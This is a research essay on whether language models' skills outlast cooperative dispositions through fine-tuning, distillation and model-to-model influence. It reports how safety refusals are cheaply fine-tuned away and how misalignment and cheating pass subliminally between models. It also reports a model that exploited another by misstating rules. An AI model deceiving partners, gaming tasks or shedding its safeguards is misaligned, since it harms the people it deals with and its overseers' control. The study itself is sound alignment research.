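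The inference is reasonable for skills that a model acquires in pretraining. Negotiation draws on arithmetic, language and an understanding of what other people want, all of which developers want to keep. Novels, news reports, court records and ordinary correspondence all contain examples of negotiation, so no filter could remove them all without discarding a large part of the training text. In this respect, negotiation resembles hacking more than medicine. A developer might stop a model from bargaining in conversation but leave intact most of the abilities that bargaining requires.

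Checking whether such a removal had worked would also be difficult. Jain and colleagues could compare their networks with one that had never learned to count *a*. The equivalent here would be a capable language model that had never encountered negotiation, and it's hard to see how anyone could make one.

The inference is weaker for strategic skills that a model learns in fine-tuning. For example, the Qwen model that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B by misstating the rules could already write plausible falsehoods, and it probably learned when to use them. That change may be as shallow as the wrappers in Jain and colleagues' networks, and a few steps of different training might undo it. Piche and colleagues did not go on to train the model on anything else, so we don't know whether this skill would outlast a cooperative disposition learned the same way.

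## Why would a skill outlast a disposition?

A skill might outlast a disposition for any of four reasons. First, a model learns most of its skills from an enormous amount of text and most of its dispositions from very little. Second, training for a disposition may change only a small part of what the model does. Third, later training may keep exercising a skill while ignoring or opposing a disposition. Fourth, a disposition has an opposite that somebody can train, which is seldom true of a skill.

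The explanations lead to different predictions about when cooperation would last. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly on the refusal of harmful requests, so applying them to cooperation is an inference.

### Data volume

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the mathematical case for data volume in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

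A language model can be treated as a program for compressing text. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store that text, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. Fitting the largest dataset well saves the most bits.

Their theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is a much smaller set of alignment data (examples that teach the model how to behave), and D₃ is a still smaller set from later training. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to D₁ and D₂ changes in inverse proportion to their sizes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less:

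F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(P_θ ‖ P_Dᵢ)

- **F** is the elastic force, which is the same for every dataset.
- **∝** means "is proportional to".
- **|Dᵢ|** is the size of dataset i and corresponds to the stiffness of a spring.
- **P_θ** is the probability distribution of the model's text, and **P_Dᵢ** is that of the text in dataset i.
- **D_KL** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical.
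- **Δ** is the change that the later training causes, and corresponds to how far a spring stretches.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 100 billion tokens and aligns it on 10 million, and a customer then fine-tunes it on 100,000. The pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data and F is the same for both, so the divergence from the alignment data must change 10,000 times as much as the divergence from the pretraining data. If the model's fit to the pretraining data worsens by 0.00001 bits per token, its fit to the alignment data worsens by 0.1 bits per token. The probability of a typical token then falls by less than 0.001% in the pretraining data and by about 7% in the alignment data. The theorem gives this ratio only up to a constant factor, so the real gap could be several times larger or smaller.

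The theorem describes a model that trains on all three datasets at once, but developers train in sequence, and the model usually sees no pretraining data during fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) explains that the model then drifts away from that data too, unless developers mix some of it back in. Without that data, it's unclear what would pull the model back.

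The direction of the change is also a problem. Ji and colleagues define fit as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher value should mean a better fit. In their theorem, this value rises for both D₁ and D₂ as the new data grows, yet they interpret the rise as a loss. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the relative size of the two changes than about whether alignment gets worse.

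Even if the theorem held for ordinary fine-tuning, it would apply regardless of what the dataset contained. It predicts that a skill learned from a small dataset would be as fragile as a disposition learned from one, and that a disposition learned from a large dataset would last.

Ji and colleagues also looked for two effects in real models. The first, resistance, means that a model is harder to move away from its pretrained behaviour than back towards it. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a snapshot after each third of the data. They then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and earlier snapshots to imitate later ones. Training later snapshots to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training loss, a measure of prediction error, in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later snapshots had also seen more text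 of the same kind, so they may simply have been better at predicting it.

Rebound means that when training moves a model further in one direction, the model returns faster under training in the opposite direction. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster before levelling off.

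The rebound was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, with more pretraining. The TinyLlama result is the most direct evidence that the volume of pretraining data matters, because model size and the fine-tuning data stayed the same. But a model with more pretraining may also learn faster from any examples, including unsafe ones.

### Depth

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

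The safety-trained Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings accounted for most of its safety. The pretrained version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only needed to supply the opening.

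Safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the safety-trained model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and this also changed the first few tokens most.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push towards a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the pretrained model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If it gives each later token 0.99, the push is 0.01. The paper proves that when a pretrained model is almost certain how an answer will continue, training barely changes the later tokens. In the Llama models it measured,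 however, the probability of the later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, which would leave a push of about 0.5. The argument therefore explains why training changes the opening more than the rest, but not why it would leave the rest nearly unchanged.

If shallowness makes safety training fragile, deeper training should last longer. Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama model further training that included 256 examples of refusals, many of which began as harmful answers and then turned into a refusal. They then fine-tuned the original and the deepened model on the same data and measured how often each gave harmful answers:

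| Later fine-tuning | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Summarising text | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The deepened model gave fewer harmful answers after all three harmless tasks, but deliberate removal still worked more than half the time. A simpler way to protect the model from the harmless tasks was to raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. With this change, the original model's rate of harmful answers was only 3.8% after summarising and 3.3% after database queries, so much of the accidental loss came from abrupt early steps. The gradual start did not protect against the harmful examples, which still raised the rate to 89.4%.

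The depth of the training's effect also depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models in stages on examples ordered from easy to hard. This suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on the same examples. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training a model to reason about safety also changes its predictions throughout the answer. Kumar and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar requests and attempts to get around the safeguards, but didn't fine-tune them further, so we don't know whether the deeper change would last longer.

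Skills may involve more of the network than refusal does. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a simple classifier read the internal activity of two models. It performed a safety task almost perfectly from any layer, but did no better than chance on a reasoning task in the first 11 layers. A model can also still recognise harm after its refusal has failed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harmful content grow stronger further into an answer.

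Refusal may be an unusually shallow disposition, because a few words decide whether a model refuses. A negotiation lasts many turns and offers many chances to defect. Tennant and colleagues trained their models to answer with a single label, which left little room for a deeper disposition to form. Hsing and colleagues trained theirs on whole discussions, including the reasoning behind each vote. If deeper dispositions last longer, Hsing's models should stay cooperative longer than Tennant's, and a skill learned only as a short answer should also fade, like the thin wrappers in Jain and colleagues' counting networks.

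### Usefulness

Almost any later training rewards general skills such as understanding instructions, reasoning and predicting what people want. Much of it neither rewards nor discourages cooperation, and some discourages it, as often happens when a model is rewarded for its own score.

Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks can improve a skill while weakening a disposition. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to summarise text raised its score on that task from 25.5% to 51.7%, but also raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. For database queries, the task score rose from 14.9% to 99.1%. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model steadily improved at its task while its harmful behaviour increased sharply.

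This comparison favours the skill, because the later training was practice in it. Training that neither rewards nor penalises a disposition also doesn't always harm it. When a safety-trained Gemma model was trained on the same three tasks, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%.

A better test is whether older skills last when the new task doesn't use them. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured skills and default behaviours separately in seven models after further training on legal or medical material, and found that both drifted. In one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, legal training slightly raised factual accuracy (+0.4%) but lowered performance across languages by 16.4%. The length of its answers, a default behaviour, changed by only 4.3%. Here a skill that the new training rarely used was less stable than a disposition, though neither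 has much to do with cooperation.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of when later training does damage. They studied a simple two-layer network that learns three tasks in turn, and divided its internal features into three groups:

- **Shared features that agree.** All three tasks need the same value, so later training leaves it alone.
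- **Shared features that conflict.** The tasks need different values, so the last task overwrites what the middle one taught.
- **Specialised features.** Only the middle task uses them. The last task never activates them, so they survive.

By this account, later training can destroy cooperation without opposing it. Programming practice, for example, would destroy cooperation if it repurposed the features that cooperation depends on, but would do no harm if cooperation had its own features.

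If usefulness determines what lasts, therefore, neither skills nor dispositions should always outlast the other. An understanding of other people should last because customer service, tutoring and fiction all exercise it. A specialised bargaining trick should fade if later training disrupts it and never exercises it. Cooperation should outlast such a trick if later training rewards cooperating, as repeated games against agents that punish defection can.

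### Direction

A developer can train a disposition in either direction. Swapping the moves in the training examples is enough to reverse a model's cooperation. The reverse of a skill is harder to define. Suppose a model has learned to win at rock, paper, scissors by predicting its opponent's moves. If a developer then trained it to lose every game, it would still have to predict those moves, so the training would reverse its tendency to win but keep most of the skill.

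Ji and colleagues tested rebound only on traits with an opposite, such as safe and unsafe answers, so their results can't show that dispositions rebound more than skills do. Rebound also occurred when they trained the negative style first and the positive one second, so it isn't specific to good dispositions.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found the same symmetry in newer models. Safety-trained models quickly became unsafe again when trained on unsafe answers, and models trained to misbehave improved quickly when trained on harmless answers. The length of the original training had little effect on how quickly they reverted.

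Their explanation doesn't rely on the size of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the new examples and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently tends to say. A strongly aligned model mostly gives aligned answers, so those have the most to lose. In the simplest version of their theory, this part of the change is proportional to:

−p · C₊ + (1 − p) · C₋

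Here p is the probability of an aligned answer. C₊, the sum of the squares of the aligned answers' shares, measures how concentrated those answers are. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer. C₋ is the same measure for the other answers. A negative result pushes the model away from alignment.

Suppose p is 0.9 and C₋ is 0.1. If the model always refuses in the same words, C₊ is 1 and the result is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it uses ten phrasings equally often, C₊ is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the result is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, so the push away from alignment is about 11 times weaker. A second term, which depends on the new examples, can add to this push or outweigh it.

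To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. So a disposition can fade without anyone training its opposite. This suggests training cooperation with varied games, partners and explanations rather than thousands of examples with the same label as the answer.

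The original training also continued to affect models after they had lost the disposition. After the reverse training, Huang and colleagues took models whose scores were back near their starting level and repeated the original training. The longer a model had trained the first time, the faster it relearned. Elasticity alone does not explain this, because these models had already returned to their original behaviour.

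Jain and colleagues' networks relearned a hidden skill in much the same way. If dispositions can also persist while hidden, a model that stops cooperating may not have lost everything it learned. Likewise, a developer who trains a model to stop defecting may only have hidden its tendency to defect.

### When a model learned it, or what it learned

Data volume and depth depend on how a model learned something, while usefulness and direction depend on what it learned. The effects of how and what are hard to separate in ordinary models, because most skills come from pretraining and developers add most dispositions later. If we compare an old skill with a recent disposition, we therefore can't tell which difference matters.

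If skills outlast dispositions because the two are learned at different stages of training, a disposition learned in pretraining should last and a skill added by light fine-tuning should fade. If the kind of trait is the cause, the stage should make no difference.

Feng and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of training stage. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, gave them texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In one experiment, every model saw the same music texts once, but the researchers varied how many came during pretraining rather than afterwards. Models that saw more of them during pretraining were worse at predicting music texts before the chemistry training but better after it.

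Every model was trained on the same music data, so neither its amount nor its content can explain the result. But timing may not be the only cause, because the early music texts were also mixed with web text. Mixing a little web text into the later music training also improved retention, though less clearly in a model with a billion parameters.

In other experiments, the researchers ran the second stage until the models stopped improving. In these experiments, training on some of the data early helped the models retain both knowledge of music and the ability to follow instructions. How long a skill lasts therefore depends partly on how a model learns it. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) also treats facts learned in one round of fine-tuning as liable to be forgotten in the next, which is consistent with lightly trained knowledge being fragile.

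Timing can matter for dispositions as well. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models that saw the same amount of misaligned data in pretraining, in either a constant or a growing proportion. After fine-tuning on aligned examples alone, the models that had seen a growing proportion gave far fewer misaligned answers. This experiment shows how well a new disposition took hold, not how long it lasted. However, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that dispositions set in pretraining still influence models after post-training.

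The order of training also matters, because later training can weaken a trait the model learned earlier. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

### A two-by-two experiment

To separate the effect of training stage from the effect of what is learned, a researcher could train four copies of a small model. Two would learn a cooperative disposition, such as cooperating when the other player cooperates and defecting when the other player defects. The other two would learn a strategic skill, such as predicting the next move of an opponent that follows a hidden rule. One model in each pair would get its examples mixed into pretraining, and the other would get the same number in fine-tuning. All four would then train on the same programming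 problems.

The researcher would measure each trait before and after the programming and calculate retention. Invented results might look like this:

| | Learned in pretraining | Learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative disposition** | 70% | 20% |
| **Strategic skill** | 90% | 60% |

Traits learned in pretraining have an average retention of 80%, against 40% for those learned in fine-tuning, so the effect of stage is 40 percentage points. The skill averages 75% and the disposition 45%, so the effect of kind is 30 points. Learning in fine-tuning instead of pretraining lowers retention by 50 points for the disposition and only 30 for the skill, which would mean that learning late reduces retention more for dispositions. Neither stage nor kind can be the only cause, because retention varies with each when the other is held fixed.

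Further versions of the experiment could test the four explanations:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Use ten times as many examples in fine-tuning | Both fine-tuned traits last longer |
| Depth | Fine-tune on full reasoning instead of bare answers | Both fine-tuned traits last longer |
| Usefulness | Replace programming with games that reward returning cooperation but need no prediction | The disposition outlasts the skill |
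| Direction | Replace programming with examples of the opposite behaviour: unreturned cooperation for one pair, wrong predictions for the other | The disposition disappears, while the skill returns quickly after a little retraining |

The experiment would also need two comparison models that go through only the later training, to correct for the practice it provides. Retraining all the models at the end would show whether a missing trait was gone or only hidden.

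A disposition is harder to teach in pretraining than a skill. A model that reads many records of cooperative games learns to predict cooperative players, but it may not cooperate when it plays. Before the programming began, the researcher would have to check whether it does, and might need a little fine-tuning to bring out the behaviour, which would blur the line between the two stages.

The other obstacle is compute. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) says that pretraining language models on enough different mixtures of natural text would take too much of it, and uses a small artificial language instead. Feng and colleagues' 135-million-parameter models show that a small version of the experiment is possible with real text. Models of that size could probably learn the moves of a simple game, but not how to negotiate.

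## What survives when weights and outputs spread beyond the developer?

Once a model's weights (its parameters) or the text it writes leave the company, the developer no longer controls how people use them in training. Skills usually survive the move. Dispositions can too, but anyone with the weights can train a disposition away with little loss of skill. Text written by one model can pass both skills and dispositions to another, and a cooperative agent can influence other agents just by talking to them.

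### The lag of open-weight models

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the gap were years, dispositions built into the closed models would shape the most skilled AI for that long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

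The lag was shorter for some models on the day their weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and a Mozilla report puts it at about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap may be wider than public tests suggest. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. All these figures concern general ability,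 so the lag in negotiation or persuasion could differ.

Someone can also have a model's weights without being able to use it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up Mozilla lists for running it has at least 64 specialised chips. Retraining a model usually takes more computing power than running it. Well-funded organisations can therefore modify the largest open-weight models, while most individuals have to work with smaller, weaker ones.

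### Safeguards and skills after modification

Most research on modified models measures whether they still refuse harmful requests, and little measures cooperation. Models can stop refusing even after further training on harmless material, partly because safety training often changes little beyond the opening of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

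General skill tends to hold up better. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning changed models' compliance with harmful requests by widely differing amounts, even when their general knowledge stayed the same or fell slightly. The changes were usually larger when the fine-tuning was not in English. *SPQR* (2025) describes a similar pattern in image generators, which often produced equally good or better pictures after harmless fine-tuning while harmful output returned. Checking only picture quality would miss this problem.

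The size of the loss varies. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Can Native Safety Travel?*) fine-tuned a safety-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters on school mathematics, which raised its compliance with harmful requests by an average of 11.58 percentage points. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*) often found no lasting loss. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters on tasks such as school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension. They trained each model for five passes through the data and tested it on 1,840 unsafe requests after each pass.

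Accuracy on the new task rose for nearly every model and task. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before, a model with four billion parameters was safer, and only the smallest gave more harmful answers on average. A test after just one pass would have shown a loss of safety that further training on the same task mostly reversed.

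Measurement error also explains some of the apparent losses in safety. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter began to answer harmful requests the same way. The automatic judge rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, even though they reflected a loss of skill rather than safety.

### Cooperation after modification

Lu and colleagues showed with GPT-4o that someone can cheaply remove cooperation from a model on purpose. There is less evidence on what happens when someone modifies a model for an unrelated purpose. The most relevant result comes from a control experiment by Hsing and colleagues, who had trained Qwen3-14B to cooperate and persuade its teammates. To test whether any fine-tuning would have made the model more cooperative, they trained another copy on 10,607 examples of general reasoning, with the same settings. Teams of five such copies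 cooperated in 31% of rounds, compared with 24.8% for teams of unmodified models and 95.6% for teams of the cooperative version.

The reasoning examples therefore did not reduce cooperation. But the original model cooperated little to begin with, and what cooperation it showed came from its ordinary training. The researchers could learn much more by training the cooperative version on the same examples and measuring how far its cooperation falls from 95.6%.

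Hsing and colleagues tested how cooperation training affected other skills. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the cooperative version's score differed from the original's by one problem. On a programming test, both versions solved 83 of 164 problems, though each solved 13 that the other missed. Cooperation, meanwhile, rose by about 71 percentage points. Since training added a cooperative disposition with so little effect on overall skill, further training may be able to remove one with just as little effect.

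### How distillation works

People can also copy a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model, in the simplest form by learning to reproduce its answers to many questions. If the teacher solves mathematics problems step by step, the student can learn the method as well as the results.

In another form, the student writes the answer and the teacher corrects it as it goes. After each token, both models give a probability for every possible next token, and training reduces the difference between them:

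loss = D_KL(p₁ ‖ q₁) + D_KL(p₂ ‖ q₂) + …

p₁ is the student's probability distribution for the first token, q₁ is the teacher's, and so on through the answer. D_KL is the measure of difference introduced earlier. Suppose the next token can only continue a harmful answer or begin a refusal. The student gives these options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. This token adds 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, to the loss. It would add nothing if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Because the student generates the text, training can correct mistakes that the teacher would never have made.

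Shang and colleagues used this method to pass on a disposition. Their teacher was a small model that had learned safety during pretraining, from material that included refusals and educational articles about harmful topics, while the students had ordinary pretraining. After distillation, the students went through the same safety post-training as the comparison model, and then through fine-tuning on school mathematics. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 5.00 points in the student with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 11.58 points in the model that had the safety post-training but no distillation.

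The student averaged 48.2% on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while the teacher averaged only 27.4%. Distillation can therefore transfer a disposition without also transferring the teacher's level of skill, and the disposition can then last better than one added in the usual way. The method also improved larger students from a different model family. The method worked because the researchers chose prompts about safety and a teacher that had learned safety early. Shang and colleagues cite other studies in which students trained on a safe teacher's own answers became less safe.

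Cooperation can also pass through distillation. Hsing and colleagues' model learned to cooperate from text written by Kimi-K2, a much larger model that was instructed to argue for cooperation.

Most developers who use distillation to catch up with a competitor want skills, so they collect correct solutions to math and programming problems. Skills also spread without a teacher model. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, distillation gets too much of the credit for the progress of Chinese models. Leading American companies pay large sums for new training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and their competitors later buy the same environments at a steep discount. Any model trained in an environment that rewards working code learns to program, but it learns to cooperate only if cooperation is part of the score.

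### Subliminal learning

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs may pick up some of the teacher's dispositions, even from solutions to mathematics problems. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They got similar results with other animals, with trees, and with a misaligned teacher. In one test, students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless reasoning. Neither people nor language models could reliably find the traits in the data.

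This works only if the teacher and the student come from the same base model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same earlier version. The researchers' later *Nature* article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition slightly to include base models that behave alike.

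Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. An invented model with two parameters, a and b, shows why. The model answers a question about numbers with a + b, its liking for owls is b, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, so the teacher's answer to the number question also becomes 1. Training the student to give the same answer raises both of its parameters to 0.5, because they affect the answer equally. The student's liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

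Now suppose the student is a different model, which answers the number question with a − b. Training it to answer 1 raises a to 0.5 and lowers b to −0.5, so it ends up disliking owls.

The same reasoning applies to skills. In another experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher, even though it was trained on no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's digit-classification outputs.

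Later work suggests that the effect is fragile in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it learned from a teacher model that favored wolves. Afterwards, it named them in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions.

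Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same limits apply to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The original researchers also caution that a favourite animal is a simple trait, Nature Asia reports. Conditional cooperation is more complex. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to spread cooperation between companies, which usually use different base models. It could matter more within a company that builds several products from the same base model.

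### Do new models inherit the character of old ones?

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. This is partly because developers often train a new model on an older model's successful answers and reasoning, which may teach the new model to be the same kind of character. New models are also trained on what people write online about ChatGPT or Claude, and may come to behave as those descriptions suggest.

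Selecting only good answers may not prevent this. Forethought describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks. They then trained a second model on the reasoning from only those attempts in which the first did not cheat. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat, probably because the first had considered cheating in its reasoning.

Forethought expects that developers can fairly easily override narrow, noticeable behaviours by writing new training data, but thinks broad attitudes could be much harder to change. By this reasoning, a general concern for the other side's interests would last longer than a habit of returning cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

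People can also keep a disposition in place. To change its written standards for its models, a company has to get many departments to agree again. Users object when a familiar model changes, as OpenAI found when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o. Other companies build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. These pressures apply only to behaviour that people already know and depend on. Forethought points out that models have no settled way of treating people other than their users. A Claude model that runs a vending machine may give customers far too good a deal or bargain very hard. Early choices about bargaining could therefore last, but so far there is little settled behaviour for later models to inherit.

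Past models give only limited evidence that newer models strongly inherit cooperation from older ones. In Affonso's tests, cooperation held steady in Anthropic's larger models but fell sharply in OpenAI's Mini models. Either OpenAI's training passed on little of the older models' cooperation, or something else in the training outweighed it.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, directly tested whether models inherit traits from text written by other models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss or contempt for humanity. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on text from the first, another fresh copy on text from the second, and so on. Text was therefore the only link between generations.

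A trait, scored from 1 to 100, counted as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's score in the fourth generation or later. When the models trained on free-form documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. Amplification was also erratic. In an experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth generation with 26 examples. Amplification usually damaged the writing, and one superstitious model eventually produced little but lucky emojis.

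Traits often faded when each generation saw only a few dozen examples. With 250 or 1,000 examples per generation, the bliss trait held steady, and in some experiments it lasted at least 20 generations. This is good evidence that text can preserve a disposition long after the original model is gone, though none of the seven traits tested was cooperation. The conditions also favoured persistence. All of the fine-tuning text came from the previous generation, whereas a real developer would mix in plenty of other material. Every generation also began from the same base model, so hidden signals of the kind Cloud and colleagues found may have helped.

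Training on preferences was the exception. Traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same model, rewarding it each round for preferring its own recent answers to the original model's. Growth mostly stopped when they started each round from the original model. A company that keeps updating one model on user preferences could therefore strengthen whichever traits users like, whether cooperation or flattery.

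### Spreading cooperation through conversation

A cooperative agent can also affect models that nobody has retrained. Hsing and colleagues' trained team members did this without the shared base model that subliminal learning requires. One trained Qwen model raised cooperation in teams of Llama 3.1 8B models from about 65% to 92%. Teams of Mistral models were harder to influence, but they cooperated in at least 85% of rounds once three of the five members were trained.

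The influence seems to work through argument. In teams with one trained member, the others switched their votes towards cooperation 61 times after a discussion and away from it 28 times. Stopping the trained members from giving reasons cut cooperation from 62% to 38% with one trained member and from 98% to 50% with four. The 50% figure is puzzling, because four cooperative votes out of five should have decided every round. Perhaps the silenced members didn't always vote to cooperate, or perhaps the figure includes the opposing team.

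A public goods game gives clearer evidence, because it has no majority vote and the researchers could measure what the untrained agents did:

| Trained agents | Average contribution of untrained agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 71.8 |
| 4 | 73.4 |

The first trained agent accounts for about half of the total increase, and each further agent adds less.

Trained agents had less influence when they dealt with others one at a time. In the Sugarscape simulation, neutral agents completed 34.8% of their trades with each other when no trained agents were present. That rate did not rise when 20% or 40% of the population was trained, and rose only to 38.2% when half was, even though the neutral agents traded well with the trained ones.

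The cooperation that spread was also easy to exploit. Hsing and colleagues say the opponents in their main team experiments always defected. Under their payoffs, a team that cooperates with a defector loses 6 points in an ordinary round, while a team that also defects loses 3. Each cooperative vote improved the two teams' combined result but doubled the loss of the team that cast it.

Argument can spread defection just as well. When a model trained to argue for defection joined a team of Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. Someone who modifies a single open-weight model can therefore change how other models behave without access to their weights.

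### After the cooperative agents leave

Hsing and colleagues let some teams reach a stable, high level of cooperation and then replaced the trained members with unmodified ones.

| Trained members | Cooperation before removal | Cooperation after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 82.5% |

Measured against the 24.8% baseline for teams without trained members, between 58% and 77% of the gain remained. But that baseline comes from different stories, and the results depended heavily on the story. Cooperation persisted almost perfectly in a story about sharing vaccines during a pandemic, but unmodified Qwen models had already scored 138 of a possible 150 points there in an earlier test. It also persisted in a story about publishing AI safety research, which is better evidence of a lasting influence because the unmodified models had scored −42 there.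 Cooperation fell more sharply in an abstract version of the game.

The remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have continued a pattern that was working. Ruling this out would require starting a new game with agents that had once played alongside a trained one, which the researchers leave to future work. The agents' parameters never changed, so any influence depends on what remains in their prompts or memory. The influence could last longer if a developer later trained a model on the conversations.

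### Which routes favour skills?

After a model's weights are published, its skills are more likely to last than its cooperative dispositions. A fresh copy contains both, but few people download a model to make it worse at programming or negotiation, while some will want to remove a disposition that gets in their way, and others will weaken one by accident. If open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models, then about that long after a closed model's release, somebody can build a similarly skilled model without its cooperative dispositions.

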